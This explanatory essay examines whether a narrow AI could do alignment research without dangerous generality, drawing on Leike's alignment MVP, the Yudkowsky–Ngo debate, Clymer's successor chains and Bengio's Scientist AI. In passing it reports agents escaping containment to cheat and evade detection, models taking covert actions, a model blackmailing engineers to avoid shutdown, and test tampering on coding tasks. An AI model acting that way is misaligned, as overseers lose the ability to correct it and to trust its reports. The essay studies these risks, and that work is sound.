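# Whether a narrowly capable AI could do alignment research without dangerous generality

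## The proposal and the three claims it depends on

One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to first build a limited AI that is good at alignment research and not much else, then use it to help with the rest of the problem. Whether anyone could build such an AI is an open question. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, regardless of how they are used. Nobody has yet found an alignment method that researchers trust to keep working once AI systems are far more intelligent than their supervisors, and since 2022 some AI developers have planned to use AI for part of the search.

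This version of the plan relies on narrow AI, meaning a system that is capable in one domain and that nobody can readily make capable in others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is capable at most intellectual work, including work its developers never specifically trained it to do. Supporters hope that a narrow system would be easier to align than a general one and still good enough to help align the general systems that come later. Critics reply that alignment research requires the same general, goal-pursuing thinking that makes an AI dangerous, and that a good alignment researcher is also good at building stronger AI.

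### What alignment researchers do

Much of alignment research is programming. Researchers write code to train or question a model, run the experiment, read long transcripts of the model's behaviour and try to interpret the results. They also design the tests, choose which problems to work on, and argue about whether a good score on a test shows anything. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, divided these tasks into two groups in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The first is implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, which is ordinary machine learning engineering that capabilities researchers do as well. The second is everything else, from deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI to working out what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected general progress in AI to automate the engineering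 anyway. He saw the alignment teams' job as automating the rest, where experts still disagree about which directions are promising.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead divides the field by how people can check the work. In empirical alignment research, they can check results with an experiment or a score. In one of his examples, a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues took existing language models, trained them further on a smaller set of examples of insecure computer code (a process called fine-tuning), and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary it and test rival explanations.

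Conceptual alignment research is work that people have to judge mainly by argument, such as deciding what a safety test fails to cover. Carlsmith's examples include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of how training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly a different goal from the one its developers wanted. The label depends on how people can check the work. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it. Work can also change category. For example, researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once pure theory.

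People in the field disagree sharply about how much conceptual work remains. Some think it is the only kind that matters, while others think it hardly matters. Carlsmith assumes that reaching a safe superintelligence (an AI much smarter than any human) requires a fair amount of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an expert-level automated researcher does not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

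### The argument for an alignment MVP

Jan Leike argued for automating alignment research in 2022. He reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny part of all the problems there are, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may be beyond what they can find by themselves. He proposed a smaller goal, which was to build an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs. He called this an alignment MVP, after the business term "minimal viable product". The more capable AIs would then help align their successors, and the process could eventually reach a full solution, if one exists.

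Such an AI would have to be more capable than the systems of 2022, but Leike saw no need for it to be smarter than the best human experts. A machine at expert level would still work faster than the experts, and its owner could run many copies in parallel. Leike thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than producing one, and he asked what the best of a hundred ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. He also thought that the field had more good projects than people to pursue them. With an alignment MVP, an organisation could make research progress by buying computing power, without waiting to find recruits.

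Leike then said that the system would not need to act in the real world or use the open internet. It would not need to be fully aligned either, because an assistant that withholds some of what it knows is still useful if it sometimes gives real help. He conceded that a closely related system might speed up general AI progress more than alignment.

Carlsmith adds, in support, that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest of the work. But he defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike's original definition required only that the system accelerate the research, and a narrow AI could meet that standard long before it met Carlsmith's.

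The MVP argument depends little on narrowness, because a general model with expert ability would serve just as well if its developers could align it. The narrow version appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They wrote that OpenAI needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains to do as well as humans at alignment research, and they expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than humans. They put "narrower" in quotation marks and did not say how narrow the systems should be. They preferred to start with language models because these have already absorbed a great deal about human values from the internet, though such training is very broad. In a list of limitations, they also acknowledged that the least capable models able to help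 might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a larger goal, which was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale to help align superintelligence. It announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and a deadline of four years. The announcement specified how capable the automated researcher should be but not how broad its abilities should be, although Leike told Filan that alignment research covers a much narrower range of tasks than a superintelligence would face.

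In 2026, OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which according to Fortune (2026) could set its own research questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he wants to work through the alignment problem with it. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, judges in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that a human-level automated alignment researcher is "in sight". Anthropic has since called automated alignment training a practical prospect for the near term.

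Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge from incremental improvements to Anthropic's existing models, which are general. OpenAI's automated researcher would work on AI as a whole. A narrow alignment researcher therefore remains hypothetical, so the case for it has to rest on theory and on what other systems can and cannot do.

### Four kinds of limit

People who expect a research AI's limits to make it safe may mean any of four limits. OpenAI invoked all four within a few paragraphs of its 2022 statement, which makes them easy to confuse.

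Whether a system is narrowly skilled depends on what it can do. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, cannot draft a letter, whatever its instructions.

Confining a general model to one task narrows only its permissions, meaning what its operators let it do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which researchers set nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a single alignment problem. Each copy had an isolated workspace, a forum shared with the other copies, storage for its code, and a server that returned a score for each idea. The copies did only alignment research, but the model was the same general-purpose Claude that other people were using for other work.

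Absence of goals concerns what, if anything, the system is trying to bring about. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that language models, as they come out of training, are not independent agents and do not pursue their own goals in the world. Leike argued to Filan that a research AI would not need long-run goals, because people could give it small, well-defined tasks and piece the answers together. Filan objected that even a small task such as "look at these results and decide what to do next" requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that the people in charge can write that view into the instructions and, during training, reward suggestions that look good to a human expert today, without waiting years to see how the project turns out.

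Limited intelligence is a matter of overall level, as when Leike asks for a system no smarter than the best human experts.

A system can have any of these limits without the others. AlphaGo's skill is limited to Go, but within that game it is neither weak nor aimless, since it plays better than any human and searches for moves that lead to a win. A language model that only continues text may have knowledge of nearly every subject without pursuing any goal.

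They also differ in how easily someone could remove them. Permissions disappear as soon as someone copies the model and runs it outside the isolated workspace. Further training can add goals or replace good behaviour with bad. In a 2026 footnote to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike remarked that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was equally smart and able to act by itself. Narrow skill, if it is real, is a property of the system itself, so a stolen copy would still be narrow. The proposal therefore needs narrow skill in particular, and evidence about well-confined general models does not bear on it directly.

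### The three claims

The proposal depends on three claims: narrow skill is enough for useful alignment research, a narrow system is easier to align than a general one, and the narrow system stays narrow when someone tries to use it for something else.

Whether narrow skill is enough depends on how much help counts as useful. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The target is that high because the work left to people limits the gain. If an AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, people still have to do the remaining 1 − *f*, so output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles output, 90% gives ten times as much, and 99% a hundred times. If a narrow system wrote and ran every experiment but could not choose among them, the time people spend choosing would limit output. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says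 decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research, which would make that limit high. But hours may be a poor measure here, because a team that has picked the wrong problem gains nothing from solving it faster.

The best evidence for this claim would be a system that performs demonstrably poorly outside its domain but produces results that alignment researchers build on. The claim would be less plausible if every assistant that researchers found useful turned out to be general, or if progress came to depend on conceptual work that draws on knowledge from many fields.

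It is somewhat plausible that a narrow system is easier to align. It would meet fewer kinds of situation, so its developers would have fewer to test, and its overseers would be experts in what it does. A fair test would take two systems of equal skill at alignment research, one narrow and one general, give both the same alignment training and count how often each misbehaves. Comparing a weak model with a strong one would not isolate the effect of narrowness, because a difference might come from intelligence alone. OpenAI's 2022 sentence combined the two comparisons by contrasting its "narrower" systems with both general-purpose systems and much smarter ones.

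The main reason to doubt this claim is that a good alignment researcher has to reason well about how AI systems go wrong, including how they deceive people and how tests catch them. Leike proposed settling the matter by measuring how good a model is at lying coherently, copying itself out of its developer's control, or persuading an engineer to copy it out, and comparing that with how much it helps alignment research. If models reliably acquired the dangerous skills before the useful ones, the claim would be much harder to defend. Even an AI that doesn't match all human abilities can become very dangerous, as Pachocki observes, if it surpasses enough of them.

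Someone might also repurpose a system built for alignment work by prompting it, training it further, or writing a new harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and scoring. The claim that a narrow system stays narrow would gain support if capable people with a substantial budget tried all of these and the system remained poor at everything else, or if success took about as much effort as building a general system from scratch. A single success with little effort would refute the claim for that system, whereas a failure would show only that the people trying hadn't done enough. Capabilities research is the obvious use to test, because it shares much of its daily engineering with alignment research.

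All three claims have to be true of the same system. A program that only checks mathematical proofs might stay narrow but contribute little to alignment. A general model that designs good experiments may contribute a lot, but it isn't narrow. An AI that is useful and easy to align, but also easy to repurpose, is safe only as long as its builders keep control of it.

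## The argument that solving alignment needs general, goal-pursuing thinking

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo spent two long sessions on a chat server arguing about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it is extremely hard. Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment work at some point. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated.

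Yudkowsky expected that once AGI existed and could become dangerously superhuman, only a few groups would have it for perhaps three months, or two years at best. Someone would have to use that time to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was releasing tiny self-replicating machines to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He meant this to show how much power such an act would take, not as a proposal. Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

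Yudkowsky considered designing the tiny machines lethally dangerous. He thought alignment research was worse because it would require an AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in tremendous detail, both of which he ranked as more dangerous. Ngo objected that these are intellectual problems, a long way from acting in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that the danger comes from a powerful mind thinking about subjects where a solution also reveals ways to do harm. He expected any workable first plan to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI's thoughts away from such subjects, but an AI doing alignment research can't avoid them.

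He never set the argument out in numbered steps, and he objected when other people called any part of it his main one. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment research that changes the outcome has to go well beyond what humans could find by themselves in the time available.
2. Finding such results takes a powerful search through possible ideas, experiments and designs for the few that would work.
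3. The first AIs able to search that well will use general ways of solving problems, because training finds these more easily than a separate trick for each problem.
4. Alignment research points this general ability at AI code and human psychology, where it can do the most damage.
5. Training rewards good results but does not settle what goal the AI ends up pursuing.
6. So, by default, the first AI able to do the research is already dangerous, and somebody has to align it before using it.

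Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens by default. He repeatedly said that his theory rules out very little, and that with enough understanding people could build an AI with almost any combination of abilities. He doubted that they would gain that understanding in time.

### Hard problems as searches

Yudkowsky describes a hard problem as a search for an input *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high, where *R*(*x*) is what happens if someone does *x*, and *S* is the score for that result. In alignment research, *x* could be a training method, *R*(*x*) the behaviour of the AI it produces, and *S* how closely that behaviour matches what people wanted. Very few methods would score well, so a researcher has to predict results and steer towards the good ones. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism. It is the same as goal-pursuing thinking, which means searching for actions or plans that bring about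 a chosen outcome.

Ordinary research involves general, goal-pursuing thinking, just as breakthroughs do. Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world and then think up experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because the scientist looks for a setup whose result depends on which hypothesis is true.

Ngo asked why a system couldn't plan without being a consequentialist, just as the part of the brain that recognises objects does its job without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work being done, not from the kind of mind that does it. His example was a malfunctioning time machine that has no thoughts but emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, it will emit outputs that kill them.

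Soares made the same point by comparing a plan to a laser that needs refocusing in fog. A plan that reliably reaches a distant target must have ways of getting back on course when something goes wrong. A human who tries to shut the AI down or change its target would also knock the plan off course, so a good planner will tend to work around such people unless its designers have made an exception for them. Yudkowsky said that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent days trying to design that exception and failed.

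Theorems show that an agent which never trades itself into a loss, such as by swapping five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, behaves as if it had consistent preferences. They don't show whether a trained AI will come close to this ideal, or at what level of ability it would. Ngo asked for predictions that the theory had made in advance, because he couldn't tell whether "consequentialism" was a precise concept or a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared the idea to probability theory, which is a tool for organising what people already know, rather than to Newton's theory of gravity, which could be tested by finding a new planet. The distinction is fair, but the step from the ideal agent to a real research AI still rests largely on his judgement.

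### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the ability to driving to explain why he expected it to be general. A system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, even if it had never driven a blue car and never needed to, because what it learned works for both. A developer could train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability to drive them.

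His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, yet their descendants could build nuclear power plants, a skill that had never been selected for. Ngo thought humans were a special case, because people inherit very little knowledge through their genes and have to relearn nearly everything, which favours general learning, while AI training has no such bottleneck. He also doubted that humans think fundamentally differently from chimpanzees, since their brains are so similar and the two lineages split so recently. He thought chimpanzees already have a good deal of general intelligence, but nothing in their lives directed it at technology.

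The comparison works best when two tasks are as similar as driving red and blue cars. Experiments to make a model more honest and experiments to make it better at coding may well be that similar, but it is less obvious that alignment research and seizing power are. Ngo asked what separates designing tiny machines from protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved without being able to do much else. Yudkowsky agreed that this might matter a great deal. If the two tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps just build the next AlphaFold, and it would be as safe as the last one. He didn't believe they did, but he also said he couldn't have predicted that a system well below human generality would solve protein folding in 2021. The car comparison doesn't help predict which other hard problems such a system could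 solve.

Yudkowsky granted that proving theorems might be another exception, but he saw little overlap between that and alignment research. He also said that, with luck, training might teach a system so many shallow patterns that it could engineer tiny machines without learning enough to notice the humans around it. He called this one of the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance, but he didn't expect it.

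### Understanding much and pursuing little

Ngo first replied that a system that has mostly learned to predict would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. It might understand the world better than any human while being much less of an agent. He imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal and writes a plan, reasoning about consequences without trying to bring any about.

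Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner is possible and would be somewhat safer. But he said someone could turn it into the dangerous kind of system just by giving it the real world as its situation and connecting its output to something that acts. He put the difference at one line of code. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal, and that the share would have to be too small for the AI to finish a thought about manipulating them.

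Ngo also argued that there is a wide gap between the most useful safe system and the least capable dangerous one. He reasoned that evolution prepared human brains a great deal for competing with other humans and very little for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but said that people who don't understand what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push scientific ability alone.

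Yudkowsky normally treats the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but here he thought it mattered. He thought that if an AI had learned only from subjects like mathematics and was as intelligent as the village idiot, people could probably get some useful output from it without the world ending. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level, because he thought the quirks that keep people from pursuing their goals effectively begin to fade by that point. So both men accepted that some general systems are safe enough to use, but they disagreed about whether such a system could do anything that mattered. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any pivotal act that a mind only slightly smarter than a human could carry out.

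The argument relies heavily on its first premise here. Jan Leike's alignment MVP only has to speed up the research, with humans still doing part of it. If a series of modest contributions is enough, no single AI needs a search powerful enough to be lethal. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for an alignment newsletter, leaned towards this view. He expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deep planning, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. He wished the two debaters had spent more time on whether a narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans, which he saw as a major crux.

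Yudkowsky told Shah that an AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because of the powerful work it does, even if it does that work in a narrow way. He compared asking for a weak system to do it to asking for water that isn't wet. Ngo corrected the word "narrow", saying he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general one that only answers questions. In his replies, he therefore defends using AI for alignment research much more than using narrow AI for it.

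### What language models have shown since

The two men also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky saw it as a huge collection of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that making such models larger would not by itself lead to AGI, and that a different kind of system would end the world first, though he said he could be wrong. But GPT-3 was even more general than he had predicted, and he thought this supported his side of a 2008 argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each subject.

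Ngo saw no sharp line between memorising patterns and understanding, because to memorise enough patterns, a system has to start working out how they fit together. He admitted he had come to this view only after seeing OpenAI's models. He expected AI to become superhuman at programming, many office jobs and many kinds of science while still being far less general than people had assumed that work would require.

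OpenAI estimates that systems descended from GPT-3 now finish many short research tasks on their own. This fits Ngo's picture of gradual progress better than the view that language models are shallow. No AI has done decisive alignment research, so this progress doesn't test the claim about it. Nor does it settle Yudkowsky's forecast, which was about larger models alone, because developers have also added another kind of training. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how models first learn to imitate human writing, and then developers reward them for answers that users approve of.

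That addition complicates one of Ngo's reasons for optimism. In 2021 he took comfort from the fact that GPT-3 could reason without first going through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to perform tasks in complicated environments for reward. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if reasoning required it. GPT-3 did show that some reasoning is possible without it, but developers have since gone beyond the way GPT-3 was trained.

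Newer AI agents certainly pursue goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. This is evidence against the hope that capable language models would remain passive. It is weaker evidence about systems that learn only to predict, because these agents had also learned to get results.

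### A smarter AI, or a chain of modest ones

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't simply direct an AI to solve alignment. A human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, they say, and would admit this if it were honest. In their view, solving it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust such an AI before alignment is solved.

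They explain why they set the level so high in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Proposals for solving alignment directly, without handing it to an AI, tend to require a much deeper understanding of how to build intelligence, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could succeed would also be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive. They add that humans couldn't tell its correct solutions from wrong ones, and that even noticing a bad plan doesn't give developers a way to stop the AI from producing more.

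Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers need agents they can trust with machine learning research tasks about a year long, not a genius. He argued that thousands of these agents working together could do more than any individual genius. He also asked why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

He distinguishes this from a much harder standard he calls the "god emperor test", which an AI passes only if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. He thinks most humans would fail, including a kind and ethical college friend who said he would replace all living people with a soup of blissful computing matter if he could. A research agent faces no such test. To take over, it would have to disobey while doing a task similar to the ones it had in training.

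The first trustworthy agents would then train slightly more capable ones, and so on. Clymer suggests two ways an agent that can handle twelve-month tasks could supervise one learning to handle twenty-four-month tasks. Many copies of the weaker agent could divide up the grading of the stronger one. Or the weaker agent could collect difficult forecasting questions from historical records and withhold the answers, so that it could grade answers it couldn't have produced. No generation would have to align anything vastly smarter than itself, and the amount of checking would grow as the systems being checked became more capable.

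A user posting as Vaniver objected that the plan assumes what it is meant to produce. An agent that people can trust with a year of research is closer to a solution to alignment than to any existing system, and Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A programmer can at least check automatically whether the model has tampered with the tests, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI will make it more obedient in situations nobody has tried.

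Clymer had said that it could go either way whether early agents learn to follow instructions or to scheme, meaning to hide their aims from their overseers. Vaniver answered that a question can look open only because the person asking hasn't seen the short argument that settles it. The example was the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone might give each digit an equal chance, but one of the numbers being multiplied is 10, so the last digit has to be 0. Clymer replied that he had found no argument for doom nearly as clean, and he's right that the debate contains none.

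They then discussed how existing models behave. Vaniver cited a 2025 report on models that took covert actions against instructions, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Clymer answered that the models misbehaved very rarely in most of its tests, and that in some of the others it was unclear what they were supposed to do. One of the report's authors said that o3 took covert actions more often than o4-mini, but mostly agreed that current models are not consistent schemers. Clymer had also looked into an Anthropic case, mentioned in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, in which a model tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. He found that blackmail became much less common when he removed a line telling the model to do anything to achieve its goals, and fell to a few per cent when he told it to respect company policy. That rate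 is reassuring for a chatbot, but less so for an agent that will help decide what its successors are like.

### What happens to 98% over many steps

Vaniver also pointed out that the chance of alignment surviving can shrink with each step in a chain of successors. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. These figures assume that the first system is aligned. If the chance of that is only 50%, they fall to about 41% and 18%.

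Making the steps smaller helps only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step. Fifty steps that each have a 99.6% chance of success have about an 82% chance of all succeeding, the same as ten steps at 98%.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps fail independently, and the answer depends heavily on that. If all the risk comes from a single shared flaw, such as a 2% chance that the training method never worked, the whole chain has a 98% chance of success however long it is. If instead no two steps would ever fail together, the chance of success is 80% after ten steps and zero after fifty. The independent figures lie between these extremes, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

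The 98% could also change from one generation to the next. Clymer expects it to rise, since agents that follow instructions well should be good at building successors that follow them better. In his view, a system that starts out partly aligned would lead to more aligned ones. Vaniver expects new kinds of problems to appear as systems become more capable. A method that stops a model from inventing facts does little to stop it from flattering its users, and an aligned assistant may not know how to align a legislator. The calculation also ignores the chance that developers might catch a failed step and repeat it, though they could do this only if the failure shows before the next generation takes over the checking.

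Clymer's plan avoids the leap to a single superhuman solver, where the chapter's argument is strongest. But it uses capable, general agents rather than narrow ones, and Clymer concedes that these agents may already be misaligned by the time they can do year-long research.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues say that an agent combines three things. It has intelligence, meaning that it can learn and then apply what it has learned. It has affordances, which are ways to affect the world, and it pursues goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence and has as little as possible of the other two. If it worked, it would undercut the claim that useful research requires an AI with goals.

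It has two parts. A world model comes up with theories about what caused the observations it has, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. For a question *q* and data *D*, the ideal answer is an average over all the theories *T*:

*P*(answer | *q*, *D*) = Σ *P*(answer | *q*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*)

The system averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are more probable given the data. This average has only one correct value, so the system can't choose an answer for its effect on people. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch to approximate this average. The finished system could help with safety research, or it could block an ordinary AI agent's actions when it predicts they will be harmful.

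In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical case for its safety. During training, the system learns to treat "someone claimed X" as a different statement from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Its rewards depend only on how well its theories explain the data, never on what happens after it answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. To cause serious harm, the system would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in its training pushes it towards that. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of accidentally training a dangerous system is extremely small.

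The main objection is that research involves choosing as well as predicting, so the goal-pursuit may move elsewhere. A Scientist AI can estimate what an experiment would show, but somebody still has to decide which experiments to ask about. If a program asks it about ten thousand possible experiments and runs the most promising, the program and the predictor together carry out the search Yudkowsky described, with the predictor supplying *R* and the program supplying *S*. This is his earlier point about the planner that needs one more line of code. LawZero's design leaves actions such as searching and using tools to separate code that people can inspect, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates too risky. The inspectable code makes the goal visible, which is an improvement over an agent whose goals nobody can read, but the safety of the whole system then depends on who writes the program.

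Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI might be less dangerous if it did science only on observations it had no part in causing, instead of running its own experiments. But he knew of no pivotal act for which such an AI would be enough.

*AI and World Models* (2026) separately objects that Bengio's short-term plans build both parts out of neural networks. Nobody has a workable theory of what such a network has learned, so nobody can prove general results about how it will behave. LawZero later avoids some of this problem by reasoning about what the training rewards rather than about the network's insides, but it still has to show that a real network meets the argument's conditions after a finite amount of training.

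Bengio's approach also faces practical obstacles. He told *The Guardian*, in an interview reported by TRT World, that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers. By January 2026 he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), but he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents and that even a safe method could be misused.

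A Scientist AI would also not be narrow. To predict how an AI will treat its users, it would need theories that cover both machines and human minds, the subjects that worried Yudkowsky. If someone stole a copy and removed the guardrail, they could ask it how to build a stronger AI, and an honest predictor would give its best estimate.

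## Whether alignment is a problem only a general intelligence could solve

Critics of the plan to build a narrow alignment researcher sometimes say that alignment is AGI-complete, meaning that only a generally intelligent system could solve it. The word "complete" comes from computer science, where it has an exact meaning and researchers can prove that it applies to a problem, but nobody has proved that alignment is AGI-complete.

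### What "complete" means in computer science

Suppose a host has a list of 100 guests that shows which pairs are friends, and she wants to find ten guests who are all friends with one another. She has no program for this, but she has one that finds ten guests of whom no two are friends. She can reverse every entry on the list, so that friends become non-friends and vice versa, and give the program the new list. Any ten guests it finds will all be friends on the original list. She has only 4,950 entries to reverse, whereas there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten guests from 100.

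In computer science, problem A reduces to problem B if there is a quick way to rewrite any case of A as a case of B with the same answer. A program that solves B can then be used to solve A, so B is at least as hard as A, ignoring the work of rewriting. To show that B is hard, someone has to rewrite a hard problem as B. Rewriting B as a hard problem doesn't show this, because easy problems can also be rewritten as hard ones.

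A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The best-known class is NP, which contains yes-or-no problems where anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to a single problem about logical formulas. After that, researchers needed only one reduction to show that another problem in NP was complete. The host's problem is NP-complete in its general form, with any number of guests and any group size.

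Calling a problem "AGI-complete" means that a system able to solve it could also solve a whole class of other problems. But there is no agreement on which problems belong to the class, and nobody has shown how to convert the others into alignment. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed defining the class as the problems humans can solve, and counting a problem as complete if all the others can be quickly converted into it. Many of those problems have no formal statement, so nobody can prove that they convert into alignment.

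To show that only a general intelligence could solve alignment, a critic would have to turn unrelated tasks, such as running a company, into questions for an alignment researcher. Pointing out that alignment research draws on programming, psychology and planning suggests only that a system with all those skills could do the research, which few people would dispute. One attempt would be to ask, "What would a well-aligned AI do next if it were running this company?" A system that always answered correctly could run the company. But alignment researchers don't need to answer such questions. They look for ways to train and check AI systems, and people can build a system that outperforms them. IBM's engineers, for example, built a chess computer that beat a world champion none of them could have beaten.

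### Problems that lost the label

The older term is "AI-complete", which the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with NP-complete. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and said solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others. By the early 2010s, people had applied the label to computer vision, understanding ordinary language, and coping with unexpected events while solving any real-world problem. They also applied it to machine translation and, later, to autonomous driving.

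Systems that are far from general have since solved several of these problems, at least in part. Neural networks that only label images learned to recognise objects in photographs. Dedicated translation programs became good enough for everyday use, although they couldn't hold a conversation. Websites used to ask visitors to prove they were human by reading distorted letters, until programs learned to read them too.

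Large language models, the systems that made the most progress on language understanding, can also write code and solve mathematical problems. People who thought language understanding was closely tied to other abilities were therefore partly right, though the same view of object recognition was mostly wrong. Both problems had been called AI-complete, so the label did not predict this difference.

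Defenders of the label "AGI-complete" can reply that machines have solved only restricted versions of these problems. This is often fair, since a program that labels a photograph may not be able to interpret the scene. But the historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as a sign of intelligence. Unless someone says in advance what would count as solving an AGI-complete problem, defenders can use the same reply to dismiss any narrow system's success.

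### Two readings of the claim

People who call alignment AGI-complete may mean that any system able to solve it could do everything else. Or they may mean something weaker, that any system able to contribute usefully to alignment could also do at least one kind of serious damage.

Critics need to show only that an AI able to solve alignment would have some dangerous abilities, not that it would have every other ability. A system that could design excellent alignment experiments and break into computer networks, but couldn't drive a car or write a decent poem, would refute the stronger claim and still be dangerous.

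Even if only a general intelligence could solve the whole alignment problem, that wouldn't rule out the plan to build an alignment MVP, which could be useful while doing only a third of the work.

If capability is treated as a single scale, using a narrow AI for alignment research without dangerous generality requires a useful alignment task that takes less capability than every dangerous task. On this assumption, critics have to show that every useful alignment task takes at least as much capability as some dangerous one. Real systems are often good at one thing and bad at another, however. Without the assumption, critics have to show that any system able to do useful alignment work could also do something dangerous, or that someone could easily make it able to.

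The answer also depends on what counts as useful and dangerous. Almost any capable language model is too dangerous if writing a convincing scam email counts as dangerous, and ordinary programming tools are already useful enough if finding a bug in a safety experiment's code counts as useful. The important disagreement is over whether an AI could contribute enough to affect whether alignment succeeds without having abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

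### Elverlin's critique and his bet

Søren Elverlin made the weaker claim against OpenAI's 2022 plan in *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT. He faulted the plan on all five points of a management checklist, which asks whether goals are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, he argued that OpenAI had no good way to measure whether an AI was aligned with human values, and that it hadn't said when it would move from training models on human feedback to having AI do the research.

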